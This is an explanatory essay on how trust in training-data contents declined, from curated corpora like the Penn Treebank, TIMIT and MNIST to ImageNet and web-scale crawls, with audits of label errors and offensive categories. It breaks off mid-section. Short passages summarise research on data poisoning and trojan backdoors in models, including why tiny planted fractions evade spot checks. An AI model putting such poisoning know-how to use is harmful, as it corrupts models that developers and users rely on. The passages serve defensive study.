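# From Curated Databases to Web-Scale Training Data: How Trust in Dataset Contents Was Lost

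## What it means to trust a dataset

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The collection of examples is called a dataset. Training repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples, and the result is called a model. In many datasets, each example also has a label, the answer the model should learn to give, such as "cat" for a photograph or "past-tense verb" for a word. Because a model learns nearly everything from its training data, mistakes in the data can become mistakes in the model, so it matters a good deal whether anyone has checked the data.

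In 1995 a researcher could at least find out who was supposed to have checked a dataset. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Penn Treebank* (1995), an e-mail announcement from a Philadelphia body that distributes language data, offered the second release of a corpus (a body of text for research) in which annotators had marked the grammar of each sentence. Anyone who ordered the CD-ROM got a million words from the 1989 *Wall Street Journal*, a 300-page manual explaining the markings, and a cleaned-up copy of the material on the earlier disc. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1995) put their names to the corpus, which the Consortium's catalogue lists as *Treebank-2*, with a number and a licence. A user who found a verb with the wrong tag could write to an address the Consortium gave for questions about the corpus, and the project kept a file of updates online.

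Developers can now train a language model on Dolma, a dataset they can download from the research institute Ai2. It contains three trillion tokens (roughly, pieces of words), which is too many for anyone to have read. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that about 85% of the dataset came from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages.

The Penn Treebank is a curated database, meaning that an identifiable person or institution chose and checked the items and is accountable for them. Dolma is a web-scale dataset, a collection of millions to billions of items that programs gathered from the web. People used web-scale datasets much as they had used curated databases, on the unstated assumption that someone else had looked at the contents.

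### How long the reading would take

A token may be a whole word or a fragment of one, and averages about three quarters of an English word. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, consists mostly of predicting the next token across a very large amount of general text. The next token is itself the right answer, so the text needs no labels from annotators, which is why developers can use so much of it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) estimates that training sets for language models typically hold between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. Arcee, an American AI company, trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026).

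Take a reader who manages 250 words a minute. The Penn Treebank had about 4.5 million words at the end of its first phase, so reading it takes 18,000 minutes, or 300 hours. One person could do that in two months of office days. Now take a training set of 15 trillion tokens, which is a little over 11 trillion words:

15,000,000,000,000 × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 45,000,000,000 minutes

That comes to 750 million hours, or about 85,000 years of nonstop reading. Even ten thousand people reading full time, at 2,000 hours a year each, would need nearly four decades.

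Checking a dataset takes more than reading it. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, who built the Treebank, report that annotators took an average of 20 minutes per 1,000 words to correct part-of-speech tags assigned by a program. That is five times slower than plain reading. At that pace, the whole Treebank would take 1,500 hours, which a small team can manage, but 15 trillion tokens would take more than 400,000 years. Experienced annotators later proofread a million words of sentence structure at about 4,000 words an hour. They caught gross errors but had no time to check, for example, every attachment of a prepositional phrase.

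Programs can go through text at this scale, and developers rely on them for filtering, the automatic removal of items by rules or by a trained classifier. A filter catches what its makers thought to define. Whether filtering counts as checking the data depends on what they were looking for, and someone who has only the filtered text cannot easily tell what that was.

### The parties a user relies on

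Suppose a web page about edible mushrooms ends up in a training set. A developer who uses it assumes that the author knew the subject and wasn't joking. The developer also assumes that the website's operator serves the same page to every visitor and hasn't let the address pass to a stranger, and that the crawler, the program that follows links and saves copies, saved the page intact and covered a sensible part of the web. The biggest assumption is that the curator, who picked the page out of the crawl for a dataset, removed the spam, nonsense and dangerous advice. Finally, the developer hopes that the distributor, who hosts the files, gives everyone the same ones.

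Some datasets stretch this chain further. A link-list dataset consists of web addresses with captions or labels, and each user's software downloads the items, perhaps years after the curator collected the list. A snapshot is a copy of a changing source, such as Wikipedia, taken at one time and then reused by others. If a vandal altered an article an hour before the copying, the alteration stays in the snapshot even after Wikipedia's editors repair the live page.

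Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that web-scale datasets "hinge on implicit trust". In their list, which is close to the one above, users trust maintainers to provide accurate labels and captions, curators to notice malicious edits, download tools to fetch the right data, and websites to keep serving the same content. Most of the datasets they examined gave users no way to check whether that content had changed.

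The assumptions also accumulate, because each party builds on the previous one's work. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a small language model whose training computation anyone can audit. An outsider can replay any step on ordinary hardware and confirm that it matches the published run bit for bit. For the contents of the 332 million documents, however, they relied on the quality pipelines of the four public datasets they combined. They added only three filters of their own: a minimum score for educational web pages, a licence and size limit for code, and the removal of empty documents.

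There is even less checking further up the chain. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) described Common Crawl's "deliberate lack of curation" and found that AI developers had reflected little on the archive's limitations and biases. Developers train on filtered versions instead, but the foundation judged the filtering behind the popular ones simplistic. Common Crawl chooses which addresses to visit partly by how close a site is to the heavily linked core of the web, and many well-linked sites contain errors. The archive's staff are not negligent, because they set out to copy the web and never promised that it was true. The problem arises when developers treat a copy as though somebody had approved it.

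The word "centralised" can hide this difference. Carlini and colleagues class Common Crawl as centralised because one organisation gives every user the same fixed copy, and in that sense the Treebank is centralised too. But trust in the contents depends on whether one body is responsible for them, which is true of the Treebank and not of Common Crawl. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) reports that the month's crawl contained 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains. Those pages come from millions of authors whom no one has vetted.

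The text in a dataset may have no human author. DatologyAI, the outside company that curated all of the pretraining data for Arcee's Trinity models, also generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text and code for them, much of it by rephrasing. A reader who wants to know whether the author of that material knew the subject has to ask about the program that generated it and any text the program reworded.

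### Random, systematic and planted errors

How much any of this matters depends on the kind of error that gets through.

Random errors are often harmless. If careless workers mislabel a fifth of all cat photographs, each in a different way, then among a hundred similar pictures, eighty still have the label "cat", and the other twenty are spread over labels such as "dog", "fox" and "cushion". A model that has to fit all hundred does best by answering "cat". Researchers call such errors label noise. Carlini and colleagues note that modern neural networks tolerate a great deal of it, which is one reason the field accepted lower quality in exchange for more data. But errors average out only when the dataset has many examples of the same thing. If only one page on the web gives the founding date of a village, and the date is wrong, the dataset has no correct date to offset it.

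Systematic errors skew the data in the same direction, so adding more data of the same kind reinforces them. They can occur even when every label is correct. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. Every photograph may show a real cow and be labelled correctly, and the model still learns something false about cows. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of problems with datasets, collected similar cases from language research. In several of them, researchers removed so much of each question from a test of reading or reasoning that a person could do little better than guess. Models trained on what remained still did quite well, because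 they had picked up patterns in how the annotators wrote the items.

Expert curation does not prevent this kind of fault. Marcus and colleagues reported that the Treebank's own rules attached certain adverbs to the verb phrase in one construction and to the whole sentence in another, and that the scheme needed regularising. A model trained on the corpus would have learned the inconsistency along with the grammar. Curation did, however, provide a published description of the problem, written by the people who could fix it.

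In data poisoning, an attacker plants items in training data to change the resulting model's behavior in a particular way. These errors don't average out, because the attacker makes them agree with one another and aims them at a point where little other data competes with them. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which altering just 0.001% of an uncurated dataset was enough for some attacks.

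Spot checks are close to useless at such rates. In a collection the size of OPEN-1B's, 0.001% would be about 3,300 documents. An inspector who read a thousand documents at random would have roughly a 1% chance of finding one of them, and would also have to recognise it. The same sample would be large enough to estimate common faults, such as the share of spam, but it gives almost no grounds for confidence about rare, deliberate ones.

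The last two kinds are harder to separate than they sound. Reese and colleagues found that an attacker can potentially exploit a shortcut a model learned by accident in much the same way as a planted one.

### Three meanings of "vetted"

People who call a dataset vetted may mean that its contents are accurate, that they were obtained lawfully, or that their origin is known. A dataset can meet any one of these standards and fail the others, and much confusion arises because people hear one claim and assume the rest.

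Most users take trust in a dataset to mean confidence that it is accurate, and accuracy depends on how the data is used. *Exploring the Social Life of Data* (2026) defines data trust as a "warranted willingness to rely on data for a specified purpose under stated conditions". For example, forum posts full of folk remedies show how people write about illness but are poor evidence about illness itself. A curator could approve them for a study of informal English without judging whether they are suitable for training a medical chatbot.

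Lawfulness is a separate matter. OPEN-1B's code filter keeps only files under permissive licences, which affect whether a developer may use a program but not whether it works. An unauthorised copy of a good encyclopaedia is accurate but may still infringe copyright. Consent is a further problem. Paullada and colleagues describe the backlash when people learned that face datasets included their personal photographs from Flickr. In 2022, a Common Crawl user looked for a datasheet, a standard document describing how a dataset came about, or for any statement on copyright and privacy. Morris (2022), in *Datasheet, copyright, or privacy information for Common Crawl?*, replied on the archive's mailing list that he had never seen any such thing. He pointed to the terms of use and added that the vast majority of the material, perhaps all of it, was under its authors' copyright.

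Provenance is the record of where an item came from, who made it, and how people collected and changed it. It lets a user find the person to ask, withdraw everything from a source that turns out to be bad, or notice that ten apparent confirmations are copies of one page, though it doesn't make an item true. Such records are often poor. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites the Data Provenance Initiative, a project that audits training data, on licensing and attribution problems across widely used corpora. Even a complete record may lack what a user wants to know. An auditor of OPEN-1B can establish exactly which documents went into each training step, and a web address attached to one of them would show where a crawler found it. But the auditor couldn't tell from either of these who wrote the page, or whether a person wrote it.

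Provenance is also hard to add after a dataset has been collected. *OriginBlame* (2026) presents a tool that traces each record in a training set back to its source and contributor, and the first limitation it lists is that users cannot add provenance to existing datasets. If nobody recorded who supplied an item when it was collected, a later user has to work it out from whatever traces remain, and sometimes there are none.

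## The Linguistic Data Consortium and MNIST: data with a known keeper

American speech and language researchers began to share large datasets in the late 1980s, mostly because their funders wanted proof of progress. In 1966 a government committee had advised that further investment would not improve machine translation, and three years later the lead author of its report published an equally damaging letter about speech recognition. According to Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, translation research in the United States then all but stopped for more than a decade, and in the mid-1970s DARPA, the defence department's research agency, stopped funding speech recognition for ten years.

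Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted the funding in the mid-1980s by building his programme around evaluation. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) states that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time. The teams worked on a common task, which *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (Liberman, 2016) defines as a formal measure of performance plus a shared body of training data. NIST, the US government's standards institute, scored the results by rules fixed in advance, and the teams then met to explain what they had done. Church recalled, in a passage quoted in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

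Neutral scoring is useful only if the reference answers are correct, so the method made everyone care about data quality. The method also made data expensive. Even the largest companies could not easily afford enough of it, and universities risked having none. DARPA invited bids to run a central supplier, the Linguistic Data Consortium, and the University of Pennsylvania became its host in 1992.

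### What the Consortium took responsibility for

The Linguistic Data Consortium's original mission was to publish language data and keep it available for the long term (*April 2012 Newsletter*, 2012). An organisation paid a yearly fee and received permanent rights to every corpus released that year. For a university, the fee was about the price of a new PC. *Issues in Corpus Creation and Distribution* (Cieri and Liberman, 2000) explains that the fees covered documentation, maintenance and legal work as well as the discs.

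Acquiring data could take considerable legal work. The Consortium wanted recordings from Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, but the law forbade the broadcaster to distribute its programmes inside the country. Researchers got access only after Congress passed an act in 1996 that allowed the two organisations to cooperate.

From 1995 the Consortium also collected and annotated data itself. For one news collection, its staff labelled more than 54,000 English stories according to which of 100 chosen topics they discussed. But about half of each year's new corpora came from outside groups, which had collected and annotated the data themselves and wanted help with formatting, rights and distribution. For these corpora, a catalogue number did not guarantee that the Consortium's staff had checked the labels.

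The Consortium's contact address and revised editions helped less when corrections were made outside the Consortium. Cieri and Liberman describe how, over seven years, five sites added their own annotations to Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, without central coordination. Most of the sites also corrected the underlying transcript, each in its own way, and a group at Mississippi State University eventually took on the job of reconciling some of the diverging versions.

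### TIMIT: two hundred hours of checking for five hours of speech

TIMIT is a corpus of read speech named after Texas Instruments and MIT, whose researchers made it with DARPA funding. NIST released the full corpus on CD-ROM in 1990. The documentation, *DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus CD-ROM* (Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues, 1993), covers details from the choice of sentences to the model of microphone.

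Each of 630 speakers read ten sentences. Two were the same for everyone and revealed differences in dialect, such as whether a speaker says "greasy" with an s or a z. Five came from a set that MIT wrote to cover as many pairs of speech sounds as possible, and three came from existing books and plays. The speakers sat in a soundproofed booth and wore earphones that played faint noise, because people's voices change in an acoustically dead room. An operator listened in and, with the speaker, played back any sentence the speaker might have misread. If it contained a mistake, the speaker read it again. Regional pronunciations did not count as mistakes.

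A transcriber at MIT then typed the sequence of sounds in each sentence, a program aligned the sequence with the recording, and an experienced phonetician corrected the boundaries by hand. Before the 1990 release, MIT spent about 200 more hours rechecking the result and went through comments from users of an earlier version. The rechecking took about 40 hours for each hour of speech, or a little under two minutes per sentence.

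The Linguistic Data Consortium's catalogue entry, *TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus*, describes the transcriptions as hand-verified. Garofolo and colleagues explain that this meant a recheck for blatant errors, in which the checker changed a vowel's label only if she strongly disagreed with it. They warn that phonetic transcription is "inherently extremely subjective". They also print 23 corrections to the pronouncing dictionary that came too late for the disc, including one for "cruelty", which was missing its t. They still missed a few errors. A table of speakers by region lists the 18 women among 49 New Englanders as 27% instead of 37%, but it also gives the raw counts, so a reader can catch the mistake.

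These checks covered what the speakers said, not who they were. Most worked for Texas Instruments in Dallas, and 70% were men. The company had hoped to recruit equally from eight dialect regions but found this impractical, and NIST left a few speakers with foreign accents off the disc. Hardt and Recht count 578 speakers recorded as White and 26 as Black, and find it no surprise that early speech recognisers had marked racial biases. Accurate transcripts don't correct for an unrepresentative mix of speakers. Still, the disc lists each speaker's race, education and childhood region, which made Hardt and Recht's count possible.

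### The Penn Treebank: measuring the annotators

The builders of the Penn Treebank tested their annotators before relying on them. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, 1993), the final report to one of the project's funders, describes an experiment with two ways of tagging words as nouns, verbs and so on: tagging a text from scratch, and correcting tags that a program had already assigned. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics tried both on eight samples of 2,000 words.

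| | Tagging from scratch | Correcting a program |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per 1,000 words | 44 | 20 |
| Disagreement between two annotators | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Disagreement with a reference version | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Correcting the program's output did better on every measure, and the project adopted this method. The annotators might have agreed more only because they all started from the same output, but the bottom row is some evidence against this. The uncorrected output differed from the reference in 9.6% of words, so the annotators were clearly making changes. That evidence is limited, because the program and the reference both drew on the Brown Corpus, an older collection of American prose. The program learned its tagging from that corpus, and the team made the reference by hand-correcting the corpus's tags. If an annotator left in a mistake that the two shared, it would have been scored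 as correct.

Much of the disagreement among the correctors came from one text that repeatedly used a symbol to stand for chemical formulas. The guidelines had no rule for it, so each annotator invented one. Measuring disagreement is useful because it reveals gaps in the instructions that no individual annotator would notice.

At an error rate of 4%, about 180,000 of the corpus's 4.5 million words would have the wrong tag, although the project later switched to better programs and may have made fewer errors. Annotators could also record doubt by giving a word two tags or marking that a phrase might belong in either of two places. When they could not reliably tell whether a phrase was essential to a verb or optional, the project stopped requiring them to decide.

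Marcus reports that annotators corrected sentence structure at about 750 words an hour. At that rate, five part-timers working three hours a day could finish around 2.5 million words a year, with one person correcting each sentence once.

### The UCI repository

Other parts of machine learning managed their data less strictly. David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began collecting datasets for his own experiments and in 1987 put them online for anybody to copy. This became the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Other researchers donated data as simple tables, which got little checking before release. Some later repositories would let anyone upload data. The UCI repository quickly became popular because the tables were easy to use and let researchers compare their results with earlier ones. Aha remembers a complaint from a 1995 conference that the repository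 encouraged dull papers about tiny improvements.

One of its most popular tables, Adult, shows how sound records can still mislead. It describes nearly 50,000 people from 1994 US census data, and the task is to predict whether each earned more than $50,000. Because it includes race and sex, researchers adopted it for studying whether models are fair. Hardt and Recht report that a standard model is right about 85% of the time overall, 91% of the time for Black people and nearly 93% of the time for women. The higher figures are poor evidence that the model serves those groups well, because few of the women or Black people in the table earned more than $50,000, and a model that predicted the lower income for all of them would usually be right.

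### MNIST: following a lost recipe

MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Chris Burges, Corinna Cortes and Yann LeCun made it in 1994 from digits collected by NIST, the US national standards institute. It became the standard first exercise in image recognition, with more than 30,000 citations by 2021. Because of its source and its well-known makers, researchers had as much reason to trust it without further questions as they had for any dataset of the period.

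NIST's digits came in two sets. About 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote the training set, and 500 high school students wrote the test set, which was much harder to read. A program trained on the first set would be tested on an unfamiliar kind of handwriting, so the makers of MNIST mixed the two. They put the digits of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set, nearly 30,000 images each, and added digits from the Census employees to bring each set to 60,000. Then they shrank every image to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box and centred it in a 28-by-28 frame.

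That is nearly everything in the published description, which takes up two paragraphs of a 1994 paper. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, tried to follow it and couldn't reproduce the dataset, even though Bottou was an author of the 1994 paper and they could ask the dataset's makers questions. The paragraphs give the wrong number of digits for the student collection (58,527, when there are 58,646), and the instructions produce one zero too many and one eight too few. They also don't explain how to crop an image or what to do with stray specks.

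Yadav and Bottou reconstructed MNIST by comparing their own version with the original. They started with an odd image-shrinking routine they knew from an old software library. They then found the faintest zero in each set and adjusted their code until the grey edges matched. Once the two sets were close enough, they used an algorithm to pair up all 60,000 training images. They studied the worst matches, changed the code and ran it again. After they allowed for a few images that had shifted by a whole pixel, at least three quarters of the pairs had no pixel that differed by more than 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

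The extra zero was a duplicate in NIST's collection, which the makers of MNIST had noticed and removed. They had therefore checked the data with some care, but the published description of how they built the dataset doesn't mention this check.

A rounding error left MNIST's digits half a pixel off centre on average. Nobody working only with MNIST would notice, because the training and test images share the fault, but a model trained on properly centred digits does substantially worse on the official test. Almost half of the test images came from 48 Census employees with very clean handwriting. MNIST also has a surplus of mid-grey pixels that Yadav and Bottou could not explain.

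Yadav and Bottou also rebuilt 50,000 missing MNIST test images. MNIST's creators had prepared 60,000 test images but distributed only 10,000, possibly because computers of the time were slow, and the rest were lost. Yadav and Bottou could rebuild them because NIST still had the originals, along with a number identifying each writer. They then used the rebuilt images to test methods that people had been tuning on the same 10,000 for 25 years.

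Every method did somewhat worse on the lost test images than on the official ones. LeNet-5, a network design from the 1990s, got 0.82% of the official images wrong and 1.08% of the lost ones. The best model's error rate rose from 0.24% to 0.32%. Yadav and Bottou attribute this to a mild effect of repeatedly using the same test set, though some of the gap may reflect those 48 writers with tidy handwriting. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, and the same method was best on both sets.

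They attribute this to the fact that everyone had sat the same exam. Suppose program A gets 200 of the 10,000 images wrong and program B gets 170. Taken separately, the error rates are 2.0% and 1.7%, each give or take almost 0.3 points, so the ranges overlap and the difference could be luck. But most of the mistakes fall on the same images. Say that A alone fails on 40 and B alone fails on 10. If the programs were equally good, those 50 images should split roughly evenly, and a gap counts as significant once it reaches about

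1.7 × √(40 + 10) ≈ 12

The actual gap is 30. By their calculation, the conclusion would hold even if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons on the same images. A flawed test can therefore keep ranking methods correctly long after its error rates have become inaccurate.

### Checked data, unchecked habits

Institutions vetted these datasets. People listened to the recordings, measured how much they disagreed with one another and published corrections. Even for MNIST, NIST kept the originals with their writers identified, so two outsiders could repair the record a quarter of a century later.

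It is also fair to say that most users never checked the data. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) compare established datasets to infrastructure because once a dataset works smoothly, researchers forget the choices behind it and treat it as neutral. The half-pixel error fits that description, since for 25 years anyone could have seen it in one of the field's most studied datasets. *Cold Case* points out a smaller mistake that also fits. Later accounts by MNIST's own makers misname the two NIST collections as Special Databases 1 and 3. *Morpho-MNIST* (2018), a paper about measuring the shapes of the digits, repeats these names in its revised text, two sentences before it cites *Cold Case*.

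The habit of using data without checking it did little damage here. People can read almost every MNIST digit, so gross labeling errors would have been easy to notice (later audits did count the wrong labels in popular test sets), and the processing faults did not change the rankings. Users were right to trust the data, but mostly they had not checked it themselves, and the habit was safe only as long as someone else had.

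Checking also kept the datasets small and narrow. TIMIT has five hours of speech, and ISLRN's *TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus* (2014), an entry in a registry of language resources, lists a price of $250 for non-members. Dow Jones newswire stories make up 63% of the words tagged in the Treebank's first phase, so a model trained on it learned largely from financial journalism. The Consortium had published 164 corpora by 2000 and more than 900 by 2022, in 107 languages and varieties, but Cieri and colleagues concede that the world's data centres together have still not met the demand. By then much of the field had turned elsewhere. Paullada and colleagues describe how researchers came to dismiss skilled annotation as slow and expensive, and took their data from the web and their labels from crowd workers.

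## ImageNet: images from the web, labelled by crowd workers

ImageNet is a collection of photographs from the web that people checked one at a time, which puts it halfway between the Linguistic Data Consortium's corpora and datasets that programs assemble alone. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) presented a first version with 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, and the dataset later grew to 14 million images in almost 22,000 categories. The team at Princeton University put their names to the dataset, but the people who checked the images were strangers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone could offer small payments for small tasks.

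Most researchers used only the part that the team set aside for a yearly competition, about 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that more than fifty institutions had taken part since 2010. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto did so well that much of the field changed its methods.

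### How an image got in

ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database in which Princeton psychologists and linguists had been grouping English words into sets of synonyms since 1985. WordNet had about 80,000 sets of nouns, each with a definition, arranged in a hierarchy that places "Burmese cat" under "cat" and "cat" under "mammal".

A program sent each category's synonyms to several image search engines. The engines capped the number of results, so the program also sent longer queries ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidate images per category on average. Search engines at the time relied mostly on captions and tags, and only about one result in ten matched the category.

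Workers had to find the one in ten candidate images that showed the right object. Each worker saw a definition, a link to Wikipedia and a batch of candidates, and clicked on every image that contained the object, even if something partly hid it. Because workers made mistakes and some ignored the instructions, several people voted on each image. To decide how many votes a category's images needed, the team had at least ten people vote on a sample of them, then used those votes to estimate how likely an image was to contain the object given any combination of yes and no votes.

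| Votes so far | Chance the image is right, "cat" | Chance the image is right, "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 85% | 69% |
| 2 yes | 97% | 83% |
| 3 yes | 99% | 90% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 85% | 68% |

Voting on the remaining images continued until the estimate passed a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 95%, for example, two yes votes would be enough to accept an image as a cat, but three would not be enough for a Burmese cat. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a later review by a group that included two of ImageNet's creators, put the total at more than 50,000 workers and 160 million candidate images.

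Deng and colleagues also had a separate group of people recheck images from 80 randomly chosen categories of mammals and vehicles. The group judged 99.7% of the images to be correctly labelled.

A yes vote meant only that a worker believed the object was somewhere in the image. The competition gave each image a single correct label, but nobody had asked the workers whether the image also showed something else on the list. The votes did not measure expertise either, because the confidence scores for "Burmese cat" came from other workers' votes. If most people confuse the breed with a similar one, the procedure accepts the wrong label.

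Voting also couldn't correct for which images the search engines returned. Yang and colleagues found that the images for "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. The collection would give a false impression of Bahamians even if every vote were right.

### Counting the wrong labels

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) looked for wrong labels in ten popular test sets. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so a program first selected the labels likely to be wrong. For each dataset, a model predicted the labels of items it had not trained on, and the program flagged items where the prediction clearly differed from the given label. Five Mechanical Turk workers then examined each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they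 examined only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it. On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong.

| Test set | Contents | Wrong labels, at least |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | tiny photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 1.54% |
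| IMDB | film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | tiny photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | quick sketches | 10.12% |

These are minimum figures, because the workers saw only flagged items. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues also had experts examine about 1,900 images, roughly half of them unflagged. The experts spent 67 seconds on each label, compared with the workers' five, and found something wrong with 16% of the unflagged images. That raised the estimated error rate for the whole test set to nearly 20%.

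The higher figure combines two kinds of problem. If the flagged and unflagged groups are weighted by size, about half of the problem images contain both the labelled object and the one the model suggested. A worker who clicked yes on such an image was right, and the error came from allowing only one label per image. In the other half, the experts did not see the labelled object. These make up about 9% of all the images, roughly thirty times the 0.3% error rate from 2009. The two checks covered different images, but if the 2009 checkers knew no more about cat breeds than the workers did, they would have missed many of the same mistakes.

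Correcting the test set hardly changed the ranking of 34 models, just as rebuilding the MNIST images had hardly changed the ranking of digit-recognition models. But Northcutt and colleagues found that the ranking did change on the 1,428 ImageNet images for which workers had agreed on a better label. On these images, NASNet, a large network, ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first.

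Some of that reversal was inevitable, since no model can match both the wrong label and the right one. The selection also favoured ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to second, because that model was used to flag the images and an image entered this group only if workers preferred the program's suggested label. Still, the larger models matched the wrong labels more often, which suggests that they had learned the labellers' habits. Another possible reason, according to Northcutt and colleagues, is that researchers had spent years choosing designs that scored well on this flawed test. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected labels if correctable errors made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

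### Categories that nobody voted on

The team asked workers whether an image fitted a category, but not whether the category belonged in the dataset. Of WordNet's categories, 2,832 described people. In 2009 the team had removed those whose definitions carried a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but WordNet's editors had not marked every offensive category.

Yang and colleagues had twelve graduate students review the list, and they flagged 1,593 categories as unsafe, some because they were slurs and others because they sorted people by things like religion or sexual orientation. Crowd workers then rated how easy it was to picture each of the other 1,239, and only 158 scored at least four out of five. The rest included "philanthropist", which nobody can recognise from a photograph. Such categories should have failed the vote, since the procedure required more agreement when workers were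 unsure. But with thousands of candidate images, a few nearly always got enough votes, and people tend to say yes when asked whether something is in a picture.

The team suspended downloads of the full dataset in January 2019. Twelve years after the first release, the team announced the removal of 2,702 of the person categories (ImageNet, 2021). The competition's 1,000 categories stayed as they were, because only "scuba diver", "bridegroom" and "baseball player" described people.

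People appear in many of the other competition images, though. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, used face-analysis and nudity-detection software to find images worth inspecting by hand. They estimated that more than 100,000 people appeared in the competition data, none of whom had agreed to it. In categories such as "bikini" and "miniskirt" they found about 60 images that were pornographic, exposed someone's private parts, or were taken by voyeurs. The workers who had confirmed "bikini" had answered the question correctly, but Prabhu and Birhane argue that clear instructions to reject such images would have kept them out.

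Prabhu and Birhane's audit had a bigger effect on 80 Million Tiny Images, a 2008 dataset with no voting stage. Its creators at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had sent WordNet's nouns to image search engines and kept the results, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Deng and colleagues had estimated that only 10–25% of the images in a typical category were clean. Prabhu and Birhane found racist and misogynistic slurs among the category names, with photographs of people filed under them.

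MIT withdrew the dataset in the summer of 2020. In a statement reprinted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), the creators said that there were too many images to check, and that the images were so small that people often couldn't recognise what they showed. They said even a full manual inspection could not guarantee that every offensive image would be removed. Robitzki reported for the technology site Futurism that Antonio Torralba, one of the creators, admitted they should have screened the images by hand. The makers of LAION-5B, a far larger dataset of image links released later, didn't screen the images by hand either.

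CIFAR-10, a subset of Tiny Images with separately produced labels, fared better than the rest of the collection. Its label error rate was 0.54%, the second lowest of the ten test sets. CIFAR-100 has the same origin but ten times as many classes, and nearly 6% of its labels were wrong.

### Why models learned from bad labels

Tiny Images was useful for years even though most of its labels were wrong. One method classified a new photograph by finding the most similar stored images and taking a vote among their labels. Torralba and colleagues had shown that this worked reasonably well despite the errors, and Deng and colleagues found that it worked better on a cleaned dataset.

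Random errors can cancel out even when they are very common. Suppose a dataset has ten classes and includes 1,000 photographs of cats, and a random 40% of these photographs have one of the nine wrong labels, also chosen at random. Then 600 photographs still have the label "cat", while each wrong label has about 44. A model that fits these labels gives "cat" a probability of 60% and every other class about 4.4%, so its top answer is still right.

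More generally, if there are K classes and a share p of the labels is replaced in this way, the correct label keeps a share of 1 − p and each wrong label gets p/(K − 1). The correct label is still the most common as long as

1 − p > p/(K − 1), or p < (K − 1)/K

With ten classes, the limit is 90% noise. Near that limit, a model needs many examples. At 85% noise, 1,000 photographs of cats would include 150 labelled "cat" and about 94 with each wrong label. With only 20 photographs, the expected counts are three and about two, so a wrong label could easily outnumber "cat" by chance. A large network may also memorise some of the wrong labels instead of ignoring them.

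Suppose that all 400 wrong labels are "dog". If they fall on cats at random, "cat" still outnumbers "dog" by 600 to 400, but the limit has dropped from 90% to 50%. Suppose instead that the workers mistook all 400 long-haired cats for dogs and labelled the short-haired ones correctly. The totals are the same, but every long-haired cat is now labelled "dog", so the model learns that long-haired cats are dogs. If the same workers had also labelled the test set, the test would count the model's mistake as correct.

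Northcutt and colleagues found that most of the errors in their test sets were of this systematic kind. ImageNet's procedure could accidentally produce the same kind of pattern that an attacker can create by planting wrong labels. WordNet's category "Ancient" means a person who lived in ancient times, but search engines returned pictures of ancient artefacts, and workers approved them, sometimes because they had not read the definition. Yang and colleagues trained a network on 143 of the person categories, and it correctly identified 56% of test images overall but 89% of those in "Ancient". The network was good at recognising the artefacts, and its score did not reveal that the category was supposed to contain people.

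### Crowd workers with chatbots

Voting works best when voters make different mistakes. If three workers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right almost 90% of the time:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

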